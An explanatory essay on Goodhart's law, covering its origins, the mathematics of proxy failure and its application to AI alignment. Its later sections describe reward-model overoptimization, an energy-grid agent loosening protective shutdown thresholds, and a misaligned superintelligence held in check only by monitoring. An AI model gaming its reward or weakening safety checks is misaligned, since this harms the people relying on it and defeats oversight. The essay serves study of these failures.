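# Goodhart effects in measurable substitutes for ill-defined problems, with technical alignment as the main case

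## Goals, proxies and problems without an agreed definition

In a Goodhart effect, the link between a measure and the thing it stands for weakens or reverses once people or machines start trying to raise the measure. The effect is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who stated the idea half-jokingly in 1975. In most of the familiar cases, people knew roughly what they wanted but measured it badly. The problem is harder when nobody can yet say exactly what they want, but people must still do the work, fund it and judge the results. This is the case in research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as intended.

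Suppose an education ministry wants children to leave school able to read, calculate and think for themselves. That is the *goal*, what someone really wants, whether or not anyone can define or measure it. Inspectors can't observe these abilities directly, so the ministry judges the school by its average score on a standard test. The score is a *proxy*, something measurable that takes the goal's place. By choosing it, the ministry has *operationalized* the vague notion of a good school, that is, replaced it with a procedure that gives a definite answer, in this case setting sixty questions on a given day and counting the correct answers. Two officials who disagree about whether the school teaches well will now arrive at the same number, and this benefit explains why people keep operationalizing vague notions.

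*Optimization pressure* is how hard people or machines search for ways to raise the proxy. There is almost none if the ministry files the scores away unused, some if it publishes them, and a great deal if it pays teachers for each point.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976), in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, described an experiment in Texarkana in which private contractors brought teaching machines and individual lessons to children who had fallen behind. The contractors were paid according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test, and an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers to specific questions on the final test. The contractors argued that the agreed goal was by definition a higher score on that one test, and that they had delivered it. Most observers thought this scandalous, but the defence fails only if the goal was something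 more than the score, and the contract mentioned nothing else. Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value when the scores become the goal of teaching.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's version came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation and chose the quantity of money as a more manageable target. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in money terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In his first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart grants that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdowns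 seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. So he told a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...".

Goodhart meant the remark as a throwaway line, and he says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Chance may also explain part of what he observed. A bank that picks the series with the steadiest record picks partly on luck, so some of that steadiness would have vanished even if nobody had tried to control anything. Goodhart's later explanation, however, is that people change their behaviour because a target gives them a reason to meet it. This is the core of the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships found in past data mislead policymakers when a new policy changes how people act. Goodhart adds that the authorities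 who set a target also want to show success, and may overlook manipulation in order to claim it.

Campbell had presented a version of his paper in Hungary in May 1974, before the Sydney remark. It dealt with the statistics governments use to judge social programmes. “The more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making,” he wrote, “the more subject it will be to corruption pressures”, and also “the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the social processes” it is meant to monitor. He called these two laws, the first about the indicator and the second about the activity it measures.

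Campbell's police example shows pressure corrupting both a measure and the process it monitors. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solve. Officers can raise it by not recording complaints until the crimes are solved, which corrupts only the number. But Campbell also reports the sociologist Jerome Skolnick's finding that burglars caught in the act could get lighter sentences by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, including some that Skolnick believed they hadn't committed. The pressure therefore affected the courts too. To support his claim that corruption grows with use, Campbell compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census more, and he thought they were right. Votes had long decided jobs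 and money, while politicians had made little use of the census until recently. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the spread of auditing through British universities. She was restating the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had attached Goodhart's name to much the same idea a year earlier. She was writing about examination performance, as FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* notes. She argued that the more everyone expects a good degree class, the less an employer can learn from it about any one graduate.

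The three wordings describe different problems. Goodhart's concerns a correlation that someone tries to use for control. Campbell's adds harm to the activity itself and makes the damage a matter of degree. Strathern's is the broadest, since it covers any measure and any target, but also the least informative, since it gives no cause and doesn't distinguish slight pressure from heavy pressure. Suppose teachers drill pupils for a test in an extra hour after school and leave ordinary lessons alone. Scores may stop predicting competence, which fits Goodhart and Strathern, but the teaching is unharmed. If the teachers cancel science to make room for the drill, they also harm the teaching, as Campbell's wording describes. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a blog post by the programmer alexwlchan, draws a similar distinction between the worth of a measure and the social pressure around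 it. It cites a remark by Cat Hicks that people in technology who invoke Goodhart mostly mean Campbell. The post also attributes Strathern's sentence to Goodhart, an example of how her wording has displaced his. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) treats the law as a label for several distinct failures with different causes.

### When nobody can define the goal

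All three laws presuppose a goal that the measure can fail to capture. People can notice this failure more easily when they can define the goal well.

A builder who needs two thousand nails of a certain length has a goal that is clearly defined and easy to measure. He can count the nails, so he needs no proxy, and a supplier who tries harder to raise the count gives him more of what he ordered.

Suppose a planning ministry wants factories to make the nails that a country's builders will use. The ministry can define this goal, but measuring it is expensive. Each builder could say what he needs, but asking all of them every month would take a great many clerks, so the ministry sets a target by weight or by number. Campbell, drawing on studies of Soviet industry, described how a weight target gives a factory reason to make only its largest nails, and a number target only its smallest. The ministry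 can detect the problem because unwanted nails pile up and builders complain, and if it paid for a proper survey, it could learn how far production had departed from what builders need.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a true score *G*, which someone wants to maximize, from a measure *M*, which they maximize in practice. In machine learning, a developer wants a predictive model to make small errors on data it wasn't trained on. This goal can be defined exactly as the average error over all possible data, weighted by how likely each item is to occur. Nobody knows those probabilities, so the developer computes the average error over a sample instead. More data and new tests make this estimate more accurate.

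Some goals have no agreed definition yet. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give the example of being a good scientist. Hiring committees use "impact" as a proxy for this, and because impact is also hard to measure, they use citation counts as a proxy for impact. More money would help a committee only a little. It could read every paper and interview every colleague, but its members might still disagree about whether a careful experimenter with two lasting results is better than a prolific one with forty useful ones. A survey would not settle this, because they disagree about what to ask. Even using the symbol *G* assumes that every scientist has a true score that somebody could in principle discover.

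People can agree on clear cases of a goal they can't define. The committee will agree at once that a colleague who invents data is a bad scientist, but it has no rule for cases between the extremes. This is usual for important problems that nobody understands yet. The school has both defined and undefined goals. Being able to read a newspaper is a defined goal, though it takes effort to check whether a child has reached it. Learning to think for herself has no agreed definition, or none yet. The discussion from here on concerns undefined goals.

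### Kuhn’s early sciences, and technical alignment

Whole fields of research can lack a definition of their goal. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, describes such fields, including the study of electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century. One group of experimenters treated attraction and the electricity produced by rubbing as basic, and repulsion as a side effect. Another group thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic. Others pictured electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. They all ran experiments, and many of their observations were sound, but they did not agree on which observations mattered. Each writer therefore had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, and could choose the experiments that suited him.

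Benjamin Franklin's work gave most of these people a common framework, which Kuhn called a *paradigm*. It included shared concepts, methods and model solutions that students could imitate. Kuhn thought that once a field has a paradigm, its daily work resembles puzzle-solving, because a puzzle comes with an assurance that a solution exists and with rules about what may count as one. He warned that the most pressing problems, such as finding a cure for cancer or securing a lasting peace, are often not puzzles in this sense because they may have no solution. He added that a paradigm can draw a community away from important questions that don't fit the puzzle form.

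A *pre-scientific problem* is one whose field has no agreed concepts, methods or test of success. The people working on such a problem can still be scientists, as Kuhn considered those who studied light before Newton to be, though he thought their combined efforts added up to something less than science. The boundary between pre-scientific and mature fields is not sharp. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn allowed that the early schools had paradigms of a kind, and that a field matures by acquiring one that can support puzzle-solving.

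*Technical alignment* is the research problem of making AI systems reliably act as intended. Developers train a system towards a stated objective, and they need it to act as intended even in situations they never tested. The word “technical” distinguishes this problem from the political question of whose intentions should count.

*The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, gives a similar definition: ensuring that a system's behaviour matches intended specifications. But one of the first things it asks applicants to work out is what counts as misalignment and how it might be quantified or bounded. It also leaves open when "goal" is the right word for whatever drives a model's behaviour. The agenda compares building advanced AI to alchemy, in which researchers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good properties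 emerge.

More measurement would help with some of this, but it would not supply the missing definition. If a laboratory could record everything a model did for a year, its staff would agree that some actions were misaligned, such as deleting files that the user had told it to leave alone. They would find it harder to judge a flattering answer that the user rated highly, or a refusal that the developer wanted and the user didn't. Researchers also disagree about what solving alignment would consist of, so they have no shared theory to settle such cases.

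### The demand for a win condition

A *win condition* is a criterion, stated in advance, that decides whether a problem counts as solved. Chess has one, and so did Fermat's last theorem, which needed a proof that mathematicians would accept. The Texarkana contract came close to having one, because a score gain triggered payment. It shows that people can write down a precise criterion without having defined the goal.

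Researchers have practical reasons to want a win condition, meaning a clear test of whether a problem has been solved. A doctoral student has a few years to finish a project, and her examiners have to be able to tell that she has finished. A win condition can also show her within a day that an idea was wrong. Without one, she may spend a year on work that half her colleagues consider irrelevant and have no result that would change their minds.

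A funder has to choose among proposals, often knowing less about the area than the applicants do, and later has to account for the money. A stated criterion makes both jobs easier. Campbell suggested instead justifying social programmes by the seriousness of the problem and promising further attempts if the first one failed. Shaver and Staines replied that an administrator who talks like this has given up on leadership, because changing an institution takes conviction. Campbell had no full answer. He observed that advocates who wanted support kept promising too much, so even good programmes fell short and their managers came to dread evaluation. Anyone who asks for money to work on a problem they can't yet define faces the same temptation to overpromise.

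A deadline adds to the demand for a measurable substitute, even when the researcher and funder would be content to wait. When a company has set a release date for an AI model, someone must say by that date whether the model is safe enough to release. If nobody has settled what "safe" means by then, the company will have to decide based on whatever tests it has already run. Schmidt Sciences lists as an open question what evidence would justify relying on a test in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use), and what would show that relying on it was a mistake.

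## How a proxy and its goal come apart

A hypothetical foundation receives two hundred research proposals and has money for ten. Reviewers score each proposal, and the foundation funds the highest scorers. Its goal is to advance the field as far as it can, and the review score is its proxy. As before, *G* is a project's true value and *M* is its measured score. It is generous to assume that every project has a true value, but the assumption lets us calculate how far the ten winners will fall short of their scores.

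Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can make a score like this fail: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

### High scores contain luck

The regressional effect arises because selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. The score is *M* = *G* + error, where *G* is the true value and the error covers everything else that affects the score, such as a generous reviewer or a lucky pilot result. The errors roughly cancel across all two hundred proposals but not among the ten winners, because proposals that reviewers overrated were more likely to win.

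A simple model gives the size of the effect. Suppose that true value and error both average zero, are independent of each other, and follow normal distributions (the familiar bell curve). Then the expected true value of a project with score *m* is

E[*G* | *M* = *m*] = *m* × var(*G*) / (var(*G*) + var(error)).

Variance, written var, measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average, so the fraction is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between projects. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, and a project with a score of 3 has an expected true value of 1.5. The same answer follows without the formula when true value and error have identical distributions, because by symmetry each accounts for half of the 3 points on average. If the error variance is four times larger, the fraction is one fifth and the expected value is 0.6.

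The foundation can move from 0.6 to 1.5 by using four reviewers instead of one. Averaging four independent scores divides the error variance by four, but it doesn't reduce mistakes that all four reviewers share, such as a liking for a fashionable method.

Raw scores also mislead when reviewers judge some fields more accurately than others. Suppose the error variance equals the variance of true value in chemistry, and is four times as large in a new field where nobody knows what good work looks like. A chemistry proposal with a score of 2 has an expected value of 1.0, while a proposal from the new field with a score of 3 has an expected value of 0.6, so the foundation should prefer the chemistry proposal despite its lower score. It should heavily discount even excellent proposals from new fields, because reviewers can't yet tell which ones are excellent.

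Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. In the normal case, however, it does limited damage. A score of 4 still suggests a better project than a score of 3, and the foundation does better by following the scores than by choosing at random, though the winners will probably be worse than their scores suggest.

### Extreme scores, interventions and applicants

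In the extremal effect, a very high score comes from circumstances unlike those in which people learned to trust the score. Suppose the foundation finds that, among past grant holders who published between one and six papers a year, the more prolific ones did better work. It then funds an applicant who publishes forty a year. Perhaps each additional paper always added a little less, but the decline was too slight to notice between one and six. Or a different process may produce the papers at that level, because the applicant runs a large laboratory and is listed as an author on all its papers. Manheim and Garrabrant treat these as separate subtypes, one in which the learned relationship was too simple and one in which the relationship changes. They compare the second to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Both can happen without anyone cheating, because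 the foundation is selecting an applicant whose output is outside the range it studied.

So far the foundation has only chosen among proposals. A causal effect arises when the foundation acts on the world in a way that weakens the link between score and value. Suppose that proposals with a pilot study have tended to succeed, because colleagues are more willing to give up their time for a pilot when the idea is promising. The foundation responds by paying for a pilot for every applicant. Scores go up, but reviewers can no longer learn anything about an idea from the fact that it has a pilot.

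The intervention can also do some good. If the foundation trains all its applicants in experimental design, both their pilots and their projects may improve. But the applicants then differ less in skill, so chance accounts for a larger share of the differences in their scores, and the scores rank them less accurately. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal Goodhart effect can occur even without a mistake about how the system works. In their example, a planner places windmills according to a model of wind speeds, and builds so many that they slow the wind.

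The adversarial effect involves other people with goals of their own. Sometimes the foundation's own money creates the problem, which Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward. Applicants who know that reviewers like preliminary data may present finished work as a plan. Even an honest researcher with five ideas may submit the one she thinks will score best. She has then already selected for a high score, so her proposal's score probably owes more to luck than the foundation allows for.

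Other agents can exploit a score even when they aren't rewarded for raising it. Suppose a university has bought an expensive instrument and wants to keep it in use. It forwards only proposals that use the instrument and that reviewers tend to overrate. The foundation then picks the highest-scoring proposals, and the instrument stays in use. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this case, the university's selection rule doesn't advance its goal across all possible projects, but does among those the foundation selects by score.

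The distinctions matter because a precaution against one mechanism can be useless against another. Keeping the scoring rules secret makes them harder for applicants to game but doesn't reduce the luck in the scores. Adding reviewers does reduce the luck, but an applicant who has learned what reviewers in general like keeps that advantage.

### Rare, very large errors

The regression formula relied on normal distributions, in which very large errors are extremely rare, so a very high score nearly always needs a good project as well as a generous reviewer. The result changes if the error distribution has a heavier upper *tail*, meaning that errors become rarer more slowly as they get larger. In a power-law distribution, for example, doubling the size of an error only divides its frequency by a fixed number, so even enormous errors remain possible.

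El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out what happens as someone selects a smaller and smaller top fraction by score. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection becomes useless and strong when it becomes harmful. In every row of the table, true value and error are independent.

| True value | Error | Effect of ever stricter selection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Average true value keeps rising |
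| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Average true value rises, then stays level |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | Power law with finite variance | Average true value rises, then falls back to the average of all projects |
| Power law | Power law with a thinner tail | The score becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a thicker tail | Higher scores eventually go with lower true value |

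The level stretch in the exponential case occurs because the expected amount by which an exponential error exceeds a threshold, given that it does, is the same for every threshold. If true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the exponential error averages 0.25, a foundation that funds every project scoring above 1 gets an average true value of about 0.77, against 0.5 for projects picked at random. Raising the bar to 10 would reject nearly every project and leave the average at about 0.77.

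With power-law errors, the expected excess grows with the error. Suppose the bar is 10 and the power law has an exponent of 3.5, the value El-Mhamdi and Hoang use in their plots. A worthless project needs an error of at least 10 to pass, and its expected score if it passes is about 16.7. A perfect project needs an error of at least 9, and its expected score if it passes is 16.0. Worthless projects that pass therefore score higher on average than perfect ones that pass. An error of at least 9 is nearly as rare as an error of at least 10, so perfect projects pass only slightly more often than worthless ones.

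When error is independent of true value, excessive selection can erase everything that moderate selection gained, but it can't do worse on average than choosing at random. A better project always has at least as good a chance of passing the bar as a worse one, so the average true value of the winners can't fall below that of all applicants.

When errors are small and follow a power law, and true value is bounded, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that stricter selection starts to do harm once the selected fraction is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to that of true value. If score and true value had a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14% would be unsafe. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The foundation with ten grants for two hundred applicants would need about 0.9988, which no review panel is likely to reach. But the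 rule depends heavily on its assumptions. In one of the paper's cases, where true value also followed a power law, harm appeared only when the selected fraction fell to around one in four million.

A foundation usually can't tell which case it is in. Extreme errors are rare, so a record of fifty past grants will contain few of them, and computing any error requires knowing the grant's true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang list how to diagnose the tail from a sample as an open question.

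The most doubtful assumption is that the reviewers' errors are independent of true value, since reviewers probably make different mistakes about brilliant proposals and ordinary ones. Suppose true value is normal with variance 1 and the error is normal with variance 4. If the two are independent, the average true value of the winners rises without limit as the foundation raises its bar. Now suppose the reviewers improve, and make errors only about middling projects, those whose true value is within one unit of the average. When the bar is very high, nearly all the winners will be middling projects that the reviewers overrated, because a middling project with a large error is much more common than an extraordinary project. The average true value of the winners then levels off at about 1, so strict selection is less useful than it was when the reviewers were less accurate.

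El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that dependence between the error and the true value can also make the average true value of the winners fall without limit as selection gets stricter. In their example, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but it has a thicker tail for worse projects. Someone who checked only the average and variance of the errors would miss the problem.

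A small simulation in the same paper shows a less extreme version. An algorithm recommends items to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it has shown him, and the designers' measure underestimates this drift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang tried 100,000 settings of the algorithm and found a correlation of 0.8 between the measure and the user's actual satisfaction. The setting that scored highest on the measure, with 61,099, reached only 986 on actual satisfaction, while the best available setting would have reached 56,539. They offer the example as an illustration rather than as evidence about real recommender systems, but it shows that a measure can correlate strongly with the goal across all the options and still give its highest score to an option that does badly on the goal.

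### Reward models

AI developers saw a similar pattern when they began training language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and this training optimizes heavily for it.

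*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the classic measurement of the resulting Goodhart effect. They used a large reward model in place of the human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimized answers against a small model, the large model's scores for those answers first rose and then fell.

Developers commonly respond by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this protection depends on the tail of the reward model's errors. If the tail is light, loosening the penalty allows the best policies to reach arbitrarily high true value. If it is heavy, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no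 more useful than the original model. Such a policy can behave almost exactly like the original model and only occasionally produce an answer that the reward model enormously overrates. These rare answers raise the average reward a great deal but barely affect the divergence.

When Kwa and colleagues estimated the tails of existing reward models, the results were consistent with light-tailed error, so heavy tails may not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. An error that depends on answer quality could produce a decline without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues warn that future sources of reward may be different, because heavy tails are common in real-world data.

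### Features that the proxy leaves out

A proxy's errors need not be random. It can be accurate about everything it covers and still omit part of the goal. If the foundation judges its grant holders by how many papers they publish and how many citations they receive, it ignores whether anyone can repeat their experiments, and taking more care won't raise their scores.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this situation mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They describe the state of the world as a list of features, and people want more of each one. Increasing any feature uses up limited resources, and each feature has a minimum level. A person gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of the features, and the machine moves the world step by step towards the highest proxy value that resources allow.

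Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted feature will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, which would free some resources without changing the proxy. It could then use those resources to increase a feature the proxy covers. This would raise the proxy, so the original state could not have been the best one for the proxy.

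Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being extremely hard. As the platform optimizes the proxy, total value rises for a while, then levels off and falls. They find that total value ends up lower than it began whichever pair of features the designers choose.

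The budget alone explains some of the loss. The best use of it sets all four features at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy adds only two of the features and the omitted two can fall to zero, the platform will set the included two at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1. Whether 14.1 is a loss or an improvement depends on where the platform started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the state in their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal".

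To get a result about harm, they add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for any chosen level of value, the set of states that are within the budget and reach at least that level be closed and bounded, ignoring for now the lowest possible levels of the features. Moving forever in any direction would then either break the budget or bring value below the chosen level. Their second theorem is that this condition holds exactly when omitting any feature from the proxy can cause unlimited harm. This means that, for any level of value, however low, optimizing the proxy will eventually bring total value down to that level if the omitted feature can fall far enough.

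### When omission makes things worse

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak because the second theorem guarantees harm only if some omitted feature can fall far enough, and perhaps none can. It is also too strong because it excludes every measure of value with a worst possible level, and proxies can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

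A two-feature example illustrates the first complaint. Let *x* be happiness and *y* be beauty, and let true value be their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and resources allow any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. True value is highest when both are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is happiness alone. Maximizing it drives beauty to zero, as the theorem predicts. Since 2ʸ is then 1, 2ˣ can reach 19, so happiness and true value are both about 4.25.

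True value has fallen from 6 to about 4.25 if the world began with 3 of each, but has risen from 4 if it began with 2 of each. The proxy, the budget and the final state are the same in both cases, and compactness holds in both, so whether the proxy did harm depends only on the starting point.

Neth proposes two replacement conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every available state where true value is highest, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Given the first theorem, this implies that maximizing the proxy will miss the best available state. The happiness example satisfies the condition from either starting point, since the best state contains plenty of beauty.

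Missing the best possible state is a mild criticism, though, because hardly anything people do achieves it. Under *Actual Balance*, maximizing the proxy will eventually leave people worse off than if they had done nothing. This condition requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every available state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. It holds when the world starts with 3 of each feature, because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when the world starts with 2 of each.

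The new conditions also assume less about value. Compactness can hold for one numerical scale of value and fail for another that ranks all the states in the same order. Actual Balance needs only the ranking, and Minimal Balance needs only to know which states are best. A department that can't say how much better one year's research was than another's can still ask whether it would prefer its present output to a very large number of papers with no significance.

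We can also use Neth's numbers to help decide when a proxy is still worth using. Measuring true value takes resources, and he compares the value of those resources with the value lost by using the proxy. In the example, the best state is worth about 2.4 more than the state the proxy leads to. If learning to measure and pursue beauty as well would use up more than 2.4 in value, the crude proxy is the better choice, provided it doesn't leave people worse off than they already are.

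How far the optimization goes also matters. The theorem describes only the final state, and true value can be much higher before then. Suppose the world starts with 2 of each feature, and the machine sacrifices beauty only when it has to. It can raise happiness from 2 to 4 without touching beauty, which raises true value from 4 to 6. Raising happiness further, from 4 to 4.25, forces beauty down from 2 to zero and lowers true value to 4.25. If the world starts with 3 of each, true value rises from 6 to almost 6.6, returns to 6 when happiness reaches 4, and then drops to 4.25. A person who could see only the happiness figure would see steady progress. Neth discusses ways to stop or change course in time, but they require some idea of whether true value is rising.

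Setting a minimum for the omitted feature would also help. If beauty couldn't fall below 2, maximizing happiness would end at a total value of 6, which is no lower than the better starting point and much higher than the worse one. Funders set such a minimum when they reject any project whose researchers won't share their data, whatever its score. But a funder can enforce a minimum only for features it can check, and it may have left the feature out of the score because it couldn't check it.

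*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a related result about limited optimization, using a different model in which an AI agent pursues a fixed objective defined only over outcomes. A highly capable agent can bring about outcomes that nobody foresaw, so the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to make full optimization safe. In one example, an agent that manages an energy grid and has an incentive to reduce outages loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, which risks a catastrophic blackout.

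However, even an objective that carries very little information can improve on the starting point if the agent's capability is suitably limited. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Their proof shows that a suitable objective and limit exist, but not how to find them. The main result on catastrophe assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. They relax this assumption only partly, by allowing groups of outcomes to share a value. People can usually generalize from one case to similar ones, so a designer may have to specify less than the model implies.

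### Every feature, wrongly weighed

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines whether adding the missing features to a proxy would be enough to repair it. The paper considers "tradeoff proxies", which rise with every feature people care about but may trade one feature for another at the wrong rate.

Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which nobody can increase one feature without reducing another. Maximizing any tradeoff proxy leads to this frontier. But if the range of possible states is bounded, then for any point on the frontier, however little people value it, some tradeoff proxy leads to an outcome no better than that point. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. A proxy that rises with both can still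 be highest when the number of meals is as large as possible and customer satisfaction is zero.

In Neth's example, maximizing a proxy that weights happiness twice as heavily as beauty gives a total value of about 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. If the proxy weights happiness four times as heavily, the total is 6. Beauty falls to zero, as if the proxy had left it out, only when happiness is weighted at least nineteen times as heavily. So a rough guess at the weights does little damage in this example, and including a feature at all achieves most of the benefit. With a differently shaped budget, small mistakes in the weights could reduce the total value much more.

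Cross and colleagues also examine proxies that agree with human values in almost every state. In one example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings between them. It values three of the settings exactly as people do, but ranks the fourth, in which two trains collide, above all the others. They prove that such a proxy always exists in a continuous world, however strict the test of agreement, because one can always add a narrow spike of value at the worst possible state. As with rare large errors, agreement over most states is little evidence of the proxy's accuracy at the state an optimizer will find. But they stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist. They give no probability that training would produce one, and they call the proxy with the spike not particularly natural.

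A more basic objection concerns the trade-offs in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and in Neth's, where increasing any feature uses resources. Once those resources run out, increasing one feature always means reducing another, so an optimizer that ignores a feature can improve the others by reducing it. The meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) from NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, records a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

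In practice, features often rise together. A laboratory that keeps better records will publish faster, because its members spend less time searching for old data, and its results will be easier to repeat. A foundation that rewards only publications may then get more reliable research as a side effect. The laboratory also can't adjust each feature independently, because most of the actions it can take, such as hiring a technician or buying software, affect several at once.

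How long that protection lasts depends on how many actions the optimizer can find. If a laboratory has only three ways to publish faster, all three may also improve its records. If it has a thousand, some will probably produce papers while neglecting the records, and the laboratory has a reason to choose those if only papers count. Neth similarly argues that outside events may happen to keep omitted features from collapsing, but he thinks it unwise to rely on them. The theorems can't establish how soon a particular group of researchers, or a particular machine, will find actions that improve the measured features while neglecting the others.

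## What changes when the goal itself is undefined

The mathematical models of Goodhart effects all contain a term for true value, so the modellers can calculate how much value the proxy costs. People who work towards an undefined goal can't do this calculation, which leads to a worrying argument:

1. The goal has no agreed definition.
2. So there is no *ground truth*, an independent, trusted answer against which to check the proxy.
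3. Effort follows the proxy.
4. So the proxy and the goal can move apart without anyone noticing.

Goodhart effects may be harder to notice when the goal is undefined. Builders would complain to the planning ministry about its unwanted nails, but without a defined goal, people may not even agree on what there is to complain about. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* raises a similar worry that it could be hard to know whether safety research reduces the danger from AI.

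### Rival accounts of solving alignment

Alignment has plenty of proposed definitions, but they conflict. Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), offers one for superintelligent AI, meaning systems far better than any human expert at almost every cognitive task. In his sense, people have solved the problem if they meet four conditions:

- They avoid a *loss of control*, in which AI systems that seek power against their makers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet.
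- They gain access to the main benefits of superintelligence, such as cures for diseases.
- They build superintelligent agents.
- They become able to draw on those agents' main useful capabilities safely.

If people never build such agents, they have only *avoided* the problem. If people build the agents and keep control of them, but can use them safely for only a few tasks, they have *handled* it.

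Suppose a company builds a superintelligent system with aims that nobody intended. Strict monitoring stops the system from acting on those aims, and the company gets the useful work that people want from superintelligence. In an earlier draft, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith accepts that this case counts as solving the problem. But he had absorbed a higher standard from his early reading, which was to build systems that people would gladly trust with almost unlimited power. The company fails by that standard, because giving this system so much power could be a disaster. Carlsmith considers the higher standard unclear and needlessly ambitious.

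Carlsmith also rejects a much lower standard: building an AI that can do one technologically extreme thing with a strawberry and has a less than 50% chance of killing everyone. Supporters of this standard would use that narrow capability to make the world safer and continue from there. A system that could perform the task with a 40% chance of killing everyone would meet the standard, but Carlsmith wants "solved" to describe something closer to the whole problem.

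His own standard has also changed. The notes require people to obtain "some significant portion" of the benefits from the superintelligent agents themselves, while the later essay requires safe use of the agents' main capabilities. If people could use the agents safely only for medical research and got the other benefits from weaker AI, they would arguably have solved the problem according to the notes, but only handled it according to the essay. The essay also allows that one developer might solve the problem too late, after someone else's rogue AI is already loose. Other people would require safety that lasts, or that extends to the most powerful AI anyone could build.

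Alignment as a whole lacks an agreed definition. The accounts agree that a loss of control would be a failure, and Carlsmith thinks typical cases would be flagrant to anyone watching. Researchers can't check their tests against a catastrophe, but they can use smaller, clear cases, such as a model that deletes files it was told to keep.

Agreeing on a definition wouldn't provide a ground truth to check against either. *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* states that, strictly speaking, success requires no verification, because a system only has to be safe and useful in fact. Everyone could therefore adopt Carlsmith's definition and still be unable to tell whether a particular system met it. The history of the thermometer suggests that people can also check and improve a measure before they have a definition of what it measures.

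### Measuring temperature before defining it

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, describe the puzzle behind the history. An experimenter wants to know the temperature but can see only the height of a column of mercury. To convert the height into a temperature, she needs a rule for how mercury expands as it gets hotter, but she can't test the rule without already knowing the temperature.

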